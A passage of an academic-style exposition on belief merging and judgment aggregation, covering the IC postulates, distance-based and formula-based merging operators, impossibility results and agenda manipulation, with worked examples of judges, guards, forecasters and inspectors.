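mod(Δ(E, μ)) = min(mod(μ), ≤_E)

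Here mod stands for the set of models. The rankings must meet six conditions that mirror the postulates. Interpretations that are models of every base tie with one another and rank above all others. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking. When there are only two bases, for each model of one, some model of the other ranks at least as high. If two groups both rank ω at least as high as ω′, so does the combined group, and it ranks ω strictly higher if either group does. Majority operators add a condition corresponding to Maj, and arbitration operators add one corresponding to Arb.

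The ranking of states depends only on the profile. The constraint removes candidates but cannot change the order of those that remain. IC7 and IC8 express this property, which lets a group rank the states once and then apply different constraints to the same ranking.

The recipe satisfies IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8 for any distance and any function f. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that it satisfies all nine postulates exactly when f doesn't depend on the order of the distances, and appending the same number to two lists, or removing it from both, never changes how f ranks them. The sum, the sum of squares, Gmax and Gmin all meet both conditions.

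The *minimax* method, which compares only the largest distances, does not satisfy both IC5 and IC6. Suppose one expert expects two shares, p and q, to rise (11) and another expects both to fall (00). Minimax selects 10 and 01, where the largest distance is 1. A third expert then says that p will rise and has no view on q. IC5 and IC6 now require the group to choose 10, the only interpretation that is both selected for the first two experts and compatible with the third's opinion. But 01 is only one atom away from the third expert's opinion, so its largest distance is still 1 and minimax leaves the two tied. Gmax also compares the smaller distances, so it selects 10, with distances 1, 1, 0, over 01, with distances 1, 1, 1.

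IC4 is the most disputed of the nine. It follows from the symmetry of distance, by which ω is as far from ω′ as ω′ is from ω. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez, 2016) gives an example where this symmetry looks wrong. Anne and Bob have to choose one of four paths, w₁ to w₄. Anne ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Bob prefers w₄ and finds the other three equally good. A sensible compromise is w₁, which is Anne's favourite and not so bad for Bob, whereas w₄ is Anne's last choice. But choosing w₁ is consistent with Anne's first choice and not with Bob's, so it violates IC4. No distance can represent these preferences, because w₄ is much worse than w₁ for Anne, while w₁ is only slightly worse than w₄ for Bob.

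How much IC4 excludes is somewhat uncertain. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) states that only operators built from distances and aggregation functions satisfy all nine postulates, while Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez say only that no others are known. Either way, failing IC4 is a weak reason to reject an operator if the sources rank alternatives with different intensities.

### Merging formulas instead of interpretations

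The older method of Baral and colleagues is *formula-based*, meaning that it works on the formulas the sources wrote down. It pools the databases and selects the *maximal consistent subsets* of the pool, which must also be consistent with μ. The merged base contains whatever follows from every selected subset.

When sources are merged by maximal consistent subsets, the result depends on how they phrase their beliefs. Suppose one source has the base {a, b} and another has {¬b}. The maximal consistent subsets are {a, b} and {a, ¬b}, and both entail a, so the group accepts a. If the first source had written {a ∧ b}, which means the same, the subsets would be {a ∧ b} and {¬b}. The second does not entail a, so the group would have no view on a. This violates IC3. A designer might want this behaviour if separate entries in a database stand for separate pieces of evidence, but accidental differences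 in formatting would also change the result.

Later versions partly restore the lost vote counts by choosing among the subsets. One version keeps the subsets consistent with the most bases. In the vaccine example, the four experts' pool has two maximal consistent subsets, one with "vaccine A works" and one with its negation. The first is consistent with three experts' bases and the second with only one, so the group now accepts that the vaccine works. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that three such selection criteria satisfy Maj, but that no formula-based operator satisfies all nine postulates.

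Formula-based merging has two advantages. It can use a base that contradicts itself, since it picks consistent parts out of the pool, whereas a contradictory base has no model from which to measure a distance. It can also keep the result within what the sources considered possible. The postulate for this, *disjunction*, requires every model of the merged base to be a model of at least one source's base, if μ allows it. This is equivalent to respecting unanimity about formulas, which means that the group believes whatever all its members believe.

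Arbitration can violate this badly. The two financial experts disagree about everything except that the four shares will all move in the same direction. Gmax returns outcomes in which two rise and two fall, which both experts consider impossible. If two doctors each propose a treatment, mixing the treatments may be dangerous, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez think choosing one of the proposals is clearly preferable. *Disjunctive Merging* introduces two families of operators that satisfy the disjunction postulate without going back to formulas. *Quota operators* select interpretations that satisfy sufficiently many bases. Gmin operators satisfy the nine postulates as well as disjunction. For the four shares, Gmin returns 1111 and 0000, so one of the experts must be entirely right.

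### The three judges again

Pigozzi applied the *minisum* operator, which adds up Hamming distances, to the judges' problem. She treated each judgment set as a belief base with a single model, and the law, (p ∧ q) ↔ r, as μ.

| Interpretation | Judge 1 (111) | Judge 2 (100) | Judge 3 (010) | Sum | Satisfies the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** | yes |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** | yes |
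| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** | yes |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |

The contradictory majority result, 110, has the lowest total. This always happens when every base has a single model, because the total is then the number of members who disagree with the interpretation on each atom, summed over all atoms, and the majority answer minimizes the disagreement on each one. Minisum therefore agrees with issue-by-issue majority whenever the majority result satisfies μ. When it does not, as here, minisum selects the interpretations with the lowest total among those that satisfy μ.

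In this case three states tie as the closest under minisum, and each reverses one majority finding: 111 reverses the finding on liability, 100 the one on the action and 010 the one on the obligation. The premise-based rule and the two sequential rules that cleared the defendant gave these same three results in the earlier table. Gmax, Gmin and the drastic distance leave the same tie.

The tie arises partly because there are so few judges. Any two of the positions 111, 100 and 010 differ on exactly two atoms, so the total for each is twice the number of judges who hold one of the others, and the most common position wins. Suppose three of seven judges hold 111, two hold 100 and two hold 010. The majority result is again 110. Minisum gives 111 a total of 8 and the others 10 each, so the court finds the defendant liable, although four of the seven judges would not.

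Merging escapes List and Pettit's theorem by violating independence. Suppose that the four judges who denied liability had all held 000 instead. The same three judges would still accept r, but the majority result would be 000, which satisfies the law, and minisum would clear the defendant. The court's answer on r therefore depends on how its members voted on p and q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the explanation that merging succeeds because the constraint blocks bad outcomes. Judgment aggregation already demands consistent results, and its impossibility theorems still hold when explicit constraints are added.

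One drawback of belief merging is that it can produce ties. A court needs one verdict, so it must add a tie-breaking rule, and in the three-judge case that rule alone decides the verdict. For a database, a tie may be acceptable because a merged base can leave questions open. The judges' merged base still contains the law and entails p ∨ q, meaning that there was an obligation or that the defendant performed the act (or both).

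Ties can also produce a result that the sources' language cannot express. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (Creignou, Papini and colleagues, 2014) considers one base that contains a, another that contains b, and a constraint that forbids having both. With the sum or Gmax, exactly one of the two is true in the merged base. Many expert systems store only *Horn* formulas, roughly rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then so does that", because computers can reason with them quickly. No set of such rules expresses "a or b". One repair widens the result until it fits the language. This adds the interpretation in which both are false, so the merged base is then equivalent to the constraint alone. Another repair breaks the tie by using a fixed order to pick one of the tied interpretations.

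Candidates can also tie despite a real difference between them, because a Hamming distance counts the disputed atoms without identifying them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare two interpretations that are both at distance 1 from each of four sources. All four sources dispute the same atom in the first interpretation, while each disputes a different atom in the second. Every function f gives the two interpretations the same score. *Conflict-based operators* can distinguish them because they use the sets of disputed atoms instead of the sizes of those sets.

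### An impossibility theorem for merging

Merging has its own impossibility theorem, modelled on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez start from inputs richer than belief bases. Each member has an *epistemic state*, which may be a complete ranking of the interpretations from most to least plausible, and the member believes whatever holds in the top-ranked ones. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez drop IC4 and weaken IC3. The full IC3 requires an operator to ignore who holds which beliefs. Such an operator cannot favour a dictator, so there would be nothing for the theorem to show.

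They keep four basic postulates, corresponding roughly to IC0, IC3, IC7 and IC8, and add three conditions. *Standard domain* says that a member may rank any three interpretations in any order, including ties. The *Pareto* condition says that if every member ranks ω above ω′, so does the group. *Independence* says that the group's ranking of ω and ω′ depends only on how each member ranks those two. It resembles independence in judgment aggregation but applies to pairs of interpretations rather than single issues. If there are at least two atoms, any operator that meets all three conditions has a dictator, a member whose strict rankings the group always adopts. The other members can influence the group's ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

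Adding up ranks avoids dictatorship by violating independence. Each path gets one point for every level below it in Anne's ranking and in Bob's. Anne gives w₁ three points and w₄ none, while Bob gives w₄ one point and w₁ none, so w₁ beats w₄ by three points to one. If Anne then moves w₄ up to second place, with w₂ and w₃ tied below it, and Bob ranks the paths w₄, w₂, w₃, w₁ from best to worst, w₁ has two points and w₄ has four. The group's order is reversed, even though Anne still prefers w₁ to w₄ and Bob still prefers w₄ to w₁.

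Ordinary belief bases escape the theorem in another way, because they carry too little information to meet the standard domain condition. Two atoms give four interpretations. For any three of these, nine possible rankings put a single interpretation first. A base can produce such a ranking only if exactly one of the three is among its models, which is true of six bases, or if its only model is the fourth interpretation. These seven bases can produce at most seven of the nine rankings. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez see this as a reason to use richer inputs. A designer who follows them and lets each source report how plausible it finds every interpretation has to give up independence between pairs to avoid a dictator.

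## When the two methods give different answers from the same beliefs

A court that votes and a hospital that merges its records start from different material, so they may reach different kinds of conclusion. A fair comparison of the two methods has to start from the same beliefs. *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2015) therefore takes one profile of belief bases and one agenda, and derives the group's answers in two ways.

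On the *merge-then-project* path, a merging operator combines the members' belief bases, and the group derives its answers from the merged base. On the *project-then-aggregate* path, each member derives answers from their own base, and a judgment aggregation rule combines those answers. The two paths can give contradictory answers even when the operator and the rule both meet conditions recommended in their respective theories.

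### How a belief base answers a question

Judgment aggregation does not specify how members arrive at their answers, so comparing the two methods requires a way to turn a belief base into a judgment set. Under *projection*, a member answers yes to an issue if their base entails it, no if their base entails its negation, and "undetermined" otherwise. Someone who believes a ∧ b answers yes to a and no to ¬b. Someone who believes only a answers "undetermined" to a ∧ b.

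This may look too obvious to need a defence, but there are alternatives. A member could say yes to anything compatible with their base, for instance, and then someone who believes only a would say yes to b and also to ¬b. Everaere and colleagues exclude such policies with five conditions:

1. Logically equivalent bases give the same answers.
2. Logically equivalent issues get the same answer.
3. A member whose whole base is equivalent to the issue answers yes to it.
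4. A member who answers yes to an issue answers no to its negation.
5. A member who answers yes to an issue still answers yes after adding a belief that is consistent with their base.

They prove that no other projection meets all five. Suppose a base K entails the issue φ. Someone who believed only φ would answer yes to it (condition 3), and would still answer yes after adding K (condition 5). Since φ and K together are equivalent to K, K alone also gives a yes (condition 1). If K entails ¬φ instead, the same reasoning gives a yes to ¬φ and therefore a no to φ.

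Suppose K leaves φ open but the member answers yes. Adding ¬φ to K is consistent, so the member would still have to answer yes, but the enlarged base entails ¬φ and so requires a no. A no to an open issue fails in the same way, as long as a no to φ counts as a yes to ¬φ. Everaere and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a judgment set, and the proof needs it. Without it, a member who answered no to every open issue would also satisfy the five conditions.

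### A conclusion that no member could draw

Suppose an investigator asks three guards whether Petra was in the building last night (p). Quinn may have been there too (q). Two of the guards heard somebody inside and know that only Petra and Quinn have keys, so they believe p ∨ q. The third heard nothing but knows that Quinn never goes in without Petra, and so believes p ∨ ¬q.

Each guard's base has a model with Petra in the building and another without her. All three therefore answer "undetermined", and a rule that receives only those three answers has no grounds for a yes. Merging uses the beliefs behind the answers:

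| Interpretation (p, q) | Guard 1 (p ∨ q) | Guard 2 (p ∨ q) | Guard 3 (p ∨ ¬q) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Petra is in the building in both of the selected interpretations, so the merged answer is yes. Any IC merging operator would give the same answer, because the three bases are jointly consistent and IC2 then requires the merged base to be their conjunction, which is equivalent to p. Everaere and colleagues use these three bases to show how much judgment aggregation can lose when members' beliefs are incomplete. In the same way, the hospital units would have lost the conclusion that the patient needs blood tests if they had used judgment aggregation.

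Yes is the better answer here because it follows logically from the guards' combined beliefs, and no guard has to give up a belief. "Undetermined" correctly describes each guard's position but understates what they know together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related 2009 proposal by the philosopher Jon Williamson, who argued that a group should merge the evidence behind its members' judgments instead of the judgments themselves, and then use decision theory to reach a verdict.

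The conclusion warrants caution because it depends on the third guard's claim about Quinn, which nobody else has confirmed. If the claim is false, the group has no grounds for concluding that Petra was there. Merging does not reveal this weakness because nobody contradicted the claim.

### A belief that every member shared

The guards' two answers differ without conflicting, because "undetermined" is compatible with yes. A real conflict arises if one source believes ¬a ∧ ¬b, two others believe a ∧ b, and the only issue is a ↔ b. All three sources answer yes, since each believes that a and b have the same truth value, so an aggregation rule that preserves unanimous answers must return yes.

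| Interpretation (a, b) | Source 1 (00) | Source 2 (11) | Source 3 (11) | Sum | Sum of squares | Gmax list | a ↔ b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2, 2, 0 | yes |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **3** | **1, 1, 1** | no |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **3** | **1, 1, 1** | no |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** | 4 | 2, 0, 0 | yes |

The sum of squares and Gmax both select 01 and 10, because here they rank three small disagreements ahead of one large one. The merged base therefore entails that exactly one of a and b is true, which every source rejects. The plain sum and Gmin select 11, which most sources hold. If four sources held 11 instead of two, the sum of squares would also select 11, with a score of 4 against 5 for each mixed state, but Gmax would still select 01 and 10 however many sources held 11.

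Whether the group should keep the shared belief depends on why the members hold it. Suppose a means that one switch is closed, b means that another is closed, and a single lever moves both switches. All three sources know about the lever and disagree only about its position. The merged result describes a state the machine cannot be in, and the unanimous yes is clearly right.

*Disjunctive Merging* describes an opposite case. John and Mary want to spend the evening together. John would like sushi and then a film, while Mary would prefer risotto and then the theatre. Let a stand for sushi instead of risotto and b for the film instead of the theatre, and suppose a friend with John's tastes comes along. All three people's plans satisfy a ↔ b, but only as a side effect of what each of them wants, and nobody cares about a ↔ b itself. Sushi followed by the theatre is a sensible compromise, but strict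 respect for unanimity would forbid it.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the economist Philippe Mongin calls agreement like this "spurious". He objects to the principle that society must adopt any preference its members all share, because it ignores whether they share it for the same reasons. If their reasons differ, he argues, their unanimity should not bind the group. Mongin's argument concerns preferences, but it carries over to beliefs fairly well. The source that believes ¬a ∧ ¬b accepts a ↔ b on grounds that the other two think false. If the group doubts both sets of grounds, it also has reason to doubt what follows from them. In the switches example, the lever gives all three sources the same reason to accept a ↔ b.

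Some merging methods give up shared beliefs by design. *A Consistency-Based Framework for Merging Knowledge Bases* (Delgrande and Schaub, 2007) describes one that may leave p ∧ ¬q possible after merging p ∧ q with ¬p ∧ ¬q, because its goal is to find some "common ground" between the bases.

The plain sum does not always protect a shared belief either. The three judges in the contract case all accept the law, (p ∧ q) ↔ r, but if the court does not impose it as a constraint, minisum returns 110, which violates it. Mongin's earlier work on logical aggregation explains why this can happen. It shows that, under some technical assumptions, a rule is a dictatorship if it accepts every profile, settles each atom independently of the others and respects unanimity on every formula. With an odd number of complete opinions and no constraint, minisum settles each atom by majority and has no dictator,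 so it must sometimes override a unanimous view on a compound formula. Gmin avoids this because it satisfies the disjunction postulate. For the judges it returns 111, 100 and 010, all of which satisfy the law.

A group might instead ask that the merged base at least be consistent with every member's base. Schwind and Marquis prove in *On Consensus in Belief Merging* that this requirement conflicts with the IC postulates. The profile 00, 11, 11 shows why. Merging the source that holds 00 with one that holds 11 would have to leave both states possible. Merging the remaining source alone gives 11. Under IC6, merging all three can then give only 11, the one state the two results share, and 11 contradicts the source that holds 00.

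### A question that most members answered with no

Five forecasters are advising a couple who will marry outdoors only if the day is dry and warm. Let a mean "it will rain" and b "it will be warm", so the issue is ¬a ∧ b. Written as the values of a and b, the forecasts are 11, 10, 00, 01 and 01, so three forecasters answer no and two answer yes. With only one issue on the agenda, the majority result is consistent, so a majority-preserving rule must return no.

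| Interpretation (a, b) | 11 | 10 | 00 | 01 | 01 | Sum | Sum of squares | Gmax list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (dry, cold) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 01 (dry, warm) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **4** | **6** | **2, 1, 1, 0, 0** |
| 10 (rain, cold) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 11 (rain, warm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

All three ways of combining the distances select 01, so the merged answer is yes.

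This time a different operator would not help. Everaere and colleagues prove that every distance-based operator that meets two mild conditions will, for some profile and some single issue, contradict every majority-preserving rule. First, the distance must be *normal*. For example, two interpretations that differ on both a and b are never closer together than two that differ only on a. Second, the function f that combines the distances must increase whenever one source's distance increases and the others stay the same. The Hamming and drastic distances are normal, and the sum, the sum of squares, Gmax and Gmin meet the condition on f.

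The five forecasts are enough to prove the theorem. A normal distance depends only on which atoms differ. The forecasts 11, 10, 00 and one of the two 01s cover all four possible days. For any day, one of these forecasts matches it, one differs from it only on rain, one only on warmth, and one on both. These four forecasts therefore give every day the same set of distances, so they don't affect which day wins. The remaining 01 is at distance 0 from the dry, warm day and further from the others, so that day wins.

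This disagreement is another case of the doctrinal paradox. Three of the five forecasters expect a dry day and three expect a warm one, but only two expect both. Merging gives the same result as the premise-based rule, while the direct vote corresponds to the conclusion-based rule.

For a couple who need only a yes or no, the better answer depends on how accurate the forecasters are. Suppose each is right about rain with probability r and about warmth with the same probability, all independently, and that the four kinds of day were equally likely beforehand. If the forecasters favour a dry day by three to two, the probability of a dry day is r. The same is true of warmth, so the day is both dry and warm with probability r². If r is 0.6, that is 0.36. A dry, warm day is still the most likely of the four, but the couple would probably get rain or cold, so the vote's no is better advice. If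 r is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 and the merged yes is better. The better answer changes when r is about 0.71. A group that needs one coherent description of the day, perhaps because it also has to decide about tents and heaters, has a further reason to prefer merging.

### Asking about every possible state

The forecasters voted on only one of the four possible days. With a *complete agenda*, which contains every interpretation as an issue, they would also vote on the other three: dry and cold, rainy and warm, and rainy and cold.

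Projection onto a complete agenda loses no information. A member answers no to every interpretation that is not a model of their base. If the base has one model, they answer yes to it, and if it has several, they answer "undetermined" to each. The interpretations they did not reject are therefore exactly the base's models, which determine the base up to logical equivalence.

Everaere and colleagues show that merging operators and aggregation rules then match one-to-one. The rule that matches an operator recovers the bases from the answers, merges them with that operator, and returns one judgment set for each model of the merged base. Each set accepts its model and rejects all other interpretations. An operator and its matching rule give equivalent answers, but other pairs can disagree.

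The correspondence also translates most of the postulates for merging into conditions on the rule:

| Postulate | Matching condition on the rule |
|---|---|
| IC1 | *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every consistent profile |
| IC2 | *Consensuality*: if there are interpretations that nobody rejects, the group selects exactly those |
| IC3 | *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who gave which answers |
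| IC4 | No exact match; neutrality is not enough |
| IC5 | *Weak consistency*: if two groups each select an interpretation, the combined group selects it too |
| IC6 | *Consistency*: if two groups share a selected interpretation, the combined group selects only interpretations that both selected |

The partner of the sum of squares meets every condition in the right-hand column but does not respect unanimity. With the sources 00, 11 and 11, it selects 01 and 10, which all three members reject. The example also shows that consensuality does not imply unanimity, contrary to what Everaere and colleagues state in the 2015 paper. An earlier sketch of theirs had correctly treated the two as unconnected.

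Consensuality makes sense only because the issues exclude one another. Suppose three members vote on a and b as separate issues. All three accept a, but only two accept b. Consensuality would require the group to reject b because one member does, while majority preservation would require it to accept b. Everaere and colleagues conclude that no rule can satisfy both conditions on every agenda.

### A rule that meets most of the conditions

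Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis look for a rule that satisfies the translated conditions among the *ranked-majority rules*, which they defined in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments* (2014). These rules compare whole judgment sets by the number of votes behind each answer, and the simplest version adds up the votes. For example, seven people vote on a, b and ¬a ∨ ¬b, which get five, five and four yes votes. Majority voting accepts all three, which is inconsistent. Accepting a and b and rejecting the third issue scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, while accepting the third issue and only one of a and b scores 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. The rule therefore chooses the first option, reversing the narrowest majority.

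On a complete agenda this amounts to choosing the interpretation with the largest number of yes votes minus no votes. "Undetermined" counts for nothing. Here is how the three examples come out:

| Interpretation | Guards | Sources 00, 11, 11 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | **0** | **2 − 1 = 1** | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 10 | **0** | 0 − 3 = −3 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 01 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | **2 − 3 = −1** |
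| 00 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

The guards now conclude that Petra was in the building, since p is true in both 11 and 10. The forecasters' conflict disappears as well. A majority rejects each of the four possible days, but one of them has to happen, so the group reverses the closest vote, which was against a dry, warm day. The methods still give different answers only in the example with the shared belief, where this rule returns 11 and keeps a ↔ b, while the sum of squares returns 01 and 10. They differ there in how much weight they give to compromise, and more information does not settle that.

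With the votes added up, the rule meets all the matching conditions in the earlier table, as well as unanimity and majority preservation. The corresponding merging operator therefore satisfies IC1 to IC3, IC5 and IC6, but it fails IC4, the fairness postulate. For example, suppose one source believes a ∧ b and another believes ¬a. The first answers yes to 11 and no to the other states, and the second answers "undetermined" to 01 and 00 and no to 11 and 10. The total scores are 5 for 11, 4 for 01, 4 for 00 and 3 for 10, so the group adopts the first source's view entirely. Minisum would select 11 and 01, one state from each source. Neutrality does not prevent the unfairness because it only requires equal treatment of issues with the same pattern of answers, and here 11 has a yes and a no while 01 has an "undetermined" and a no.

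The rule favours the first source because only a source with a single model can vote yes. If sources instead answered yes to all of their models, as in the earlier sketch, the states 11, 01 and 00 would tie. The rule would then count how many sources accept each state, which is the sum operator with the drastic distance and satisfies every IC postulate. But a source with two models would be accepting two states that exclude each other, so its judgment set would be inconsistent.

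These good properties do not extend to ordinary agendas. Everaere and colleagues give an example with three voters and thirteen issues in which the same rule rejects a formula, a, that all three voters accept. The other twelve issues form four groups of three, and each of these issues gets two votes. If a is true, at least one issue in each group must be false. Accepting a scores 3 + 4 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 23, and rejecting it scores 0 + 4 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 24. So judgment aggregation can override a unanimous view too. Another version of the rule, which compares the vote counts from the highest down instead of adding them up, always respects unanimity.

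### The price of a complete agenda, and the missing constraint

The number of issues on a complete agenda doubles with every atom. Twenty atoms give 1,048,576 issues, which would take a person twelve days to answer at one per second without a break. Most of the answers would also be uninformative. On the complete agenda for three atoms, the first hospital unit's two short formulas, a and b → c, become five noes and three "undetermined" answers. If members are willing to reveal that much, it is easier to collect their belief bases directly. The correspondence is mainly useful for theory, because it lets researchers apply results from one field to the other.

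Everaere and colleagues also leave out integrity constraints, because the standard form of judgment aggregation does not use them. All the examples therefore treat every interpretation as possible. Imposing the constraint a ↔ b would remove the conflict over the two switches. Only 00 and 11 would remain, and the sum of squares would select 11, with a total of 4 against 8 for 00.

IC7 and IC8 have no effect without constraints. On a complete agenda, they correspond to two properties that the economist Amartya Sen formulated for choices between options. IC7 matches property α, which requires that an issue the group accepts on one agenda stay accepted on any smaller agenda that contains it. Everaere and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable for judgment aggregation in general, because the issues interact. In the forecasters' case, the ranked-majority rule accepts on the complete agenda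 that the day will be dry and warm, but rejects it by three votes to two when it is the only issue. Tightening a constraint in belief merging rules out some states of the world, whereas dropping an issue from an agenda leaves them all possible and only stops the group from asking about some of them.

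## How the choice of questions and vocabulary changes the result

The choice of questions on the agenda can decide the outcome. Everaere and colleagues show this with four members who each hold a different one of the four possible opinions on two atoms (00, 01, 10 and 11). Suppose the members are mechanics examining a car. Let a mean "the brakes are worn" and b mean "the steering is worn". The garage first asks them about three of the four possible states, then adds the fourth.

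| | Neither is worn | Only the steering | Only the brakes | Added later: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic 1 (00) | yes | no | no | no |
| Mechanic 2 (01) | no | yes | no | no |
| Mechanic 3 (10) | no | no | yes | no |
| Mechanic 4 (11) | no | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | no |

On the three-issue agenda, the majority rejects every state on the list. The only state left is the one where both parts are worn, so the garage concludes a ∧ b. This result is complete and consistent, and any majority-preserving rule must return it. But three of the four mechanics reject a ∧ b. (Everaere and colleagues write that every member rejects it, but the fourth believes it.)

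A mechanic's answers to the other three issues already imply an answer to the fourth. Yet adding the fourth makes the majority result inconsistent, because the majority rejects all four states and one of them must be true. The votes are now symmetrical, so a rule that treats all members alike and all issues alike has no reason to favour a ∧ b. By the same symmetry, if the garage had left a different state off the three-issue list, it would have concluded that state instead. Whoever drafts the list can therefore choose the conclusion by leaving that state out.

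Minisum merging gives every state a total distance of 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so it selects all four, and the merged base leaves every issue undetermined. The agenda makes no difference because the merging happens before the questions are considered. The lack of information in the result is also a fair reflection of the four mechanics' opinions, which cancel out.

### A chair who changes the subject

The bad list in the garage example could be an accident, but *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a deliberate case. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair therefore replaces that question on the agenda with two others.

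| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does growth imply rising prices? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The board now accepts that the economy will grow and that growth implies rising prices, so it is committed to rising prices. Majority voting gives each proposition the same answer whichever agenda it is on. If all three had been on the agenda together, the board would also have rejected rising prices, and everyone would have seen the contradiction. The chair avoids this by not asking whether prices will rise.

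Dietrich defines three levels of protection against this kind of manipulation:

- *Basic*: the group gives a proposition the same answer on every agenda that contains it.
- *Full*: the same holds for propositions that the group settles only by implication.
- *Focal*: the same holds, explicitly or by implication, for propositions that every member accepts.

Basic protection requires independence, which the premise-based rule lacks. Under that rule, the court in the contract case rejects liability by two votes to one if it asks only about liability, but finds liability if it adds the obligation and the action as premises. The strict quota rule, under which the court answers yes only if all three judges do, gives the same answer on liability in both cases. For the pairwise comparisons in a ranking of three or more candidates, however, dictatorships are the only rules that have basic protection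 and adopt the members' shared ranking when they agree on every comparison.

Full protection fails when an agenda has two unrelated issues. The three judges in the contract case accept p ∧ q by implication if the court asks them about p and q, but reject it if the court asks only about p ∧ q. Dietrich shows that on any agenda with more than one issue, the only rules that give full protection are dictatorships and rules that return the same result whatever the members think.

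Focal protection is easier to get. Among rules that respect a completely unanimous group, it is equivalent to always adopting some member's whole judgment set, though not always the same member's. One such rule chooses the most common set and lets the most senior member break ties. The strict quota rule lacks focal protection. In the contract case it returns 000, which denies both p and q, and therefore p ∨ q, although all three judges accept p ∨ q. If the court had asked only about p ∨ q, the same rule would have accepted it.

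A rule with both basic and focal protection must be a dictatorship, except on two kinds of agenda. The first has at most two issues. With an odd number of voters, the majorities on the two issues share at least one member, so some voter holds both majority answers. The second is a *nested* agenda, where each proposition is stronger than the one before, like the three cost thresholds for the bridge repair. Majority voting then returns the judgment set of the member in the middle, and adding a threshold of €2.5 million would leave the other answers unchanged. On most other agendas, a group cannot rely on its voting rule to stop a manipulative chair and needs safeguards on who writes the agenda and when.

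### Adding a question about something else

A more modest demand is that votes on one question should not affect the result on an unrelated one. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) gives an example from crowdsourcing in which several people label two photos. The first shows Paris if it contains the Eiffel Tower or the Arc de Triomphe, and the second shows Rome if it contains the Colosseum or the Spanish Steps. Votes on the Colosseum should not affect whether the group labels the first photo "Paris".

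A rule satisfies *agenda separability* if splitting an agenda into logically unrelated parts, applying the rule to each part and combining the answers always gives the same result as applying it to the whole agenda. Independence is stricter because it requires this of every issue, even linked ones. Minisum is separable, and so are several other rules that depart from the majority only to remove contradictions. Under a separable rule, if a group labels two unrelated photos, nobody can change the label on the first by lying about the second.

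The minimax rule, which minimises the largest distance to any member, is not separable. On the contract alone, it leaves 111, 100 and 010 tied, because each is at most two answers away from every judge. Suppose the court also decides an unrelated question, such as whether to sit on Fridays, and judges 1 and 2 say yes while judge 3 says no. The rule then selects a single result, which is 010 on the contract and yes to Fridays. Its distances from the three judges are 2, 2 and 1, while every other result is at distance 3 or more from at least one judge. Because this result goes against judge 3 on Fridays, it has to match judge 3's view of the contract to stay within distance 2 of every judge, so the defendant is not held liable.

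Gmax gives the same result on these votes, so arbitration operators in belief merging have this property too. The flat owners might welcome this property, since an owner who loses on the swimming pool may deserve a concession on the car park, but it makes no sense for a question of fact.

Separability gives no protection when the questions are linked. Suppose three inspectors examine the north wall of a tunnel. They judge whether the wall is cracked, whether a crack there implies that the tunnel is unsafe, whether it implies that the line must close, whether the tunnel is unsafe, and whether the line must close.

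| | Wall cracked | Crack implies unsafe | Crack implies closure | Tunnel unsafe | Line must close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspector 2 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Inspector 3 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The majority result is inconsistent. Minisum makes it consistent by reversing as few of these two-to-one votes as possible. Reversing the first is enough, so the group concludes that the wall is sound and the line can stay open. If the inspectors vote the same way on the south wall, they reach the same conclusion about it.

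Lang and colleagues use votes with this structure to show the effect of combining the two agendas. Clearing both walls now takes two reversals. Accepting that the tunnel is unsafe and the line must close also takes two, and makes all the other majority answers consistent, so the result is a tie. With a third cracked section and the same votes on it, clearing all three would take three reversals, so minisum would close the line. The answer depends on how many sections are on the same form, even though the inspectors' opinions on safety and closure have not changed.

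This may be reasonable, because three reported cracks are a stronger reason for concern than one. But a group that uses minisum should put questions together because their answers add up in this way, not because of the layout of its forms. Lang and colleagues find only two rules that pass a stricter test, which requires that merging two overlapping agendas preserve their separate results if those results agree on the shared issues. One rule returns every maximal consistent subset of the majority's answers, and the other accepts answers in order of support and skips any that contradict those already accepted. But both are less decisive, and each leaves five positions tied for the north wall alone.

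### Counting one disagreement twice

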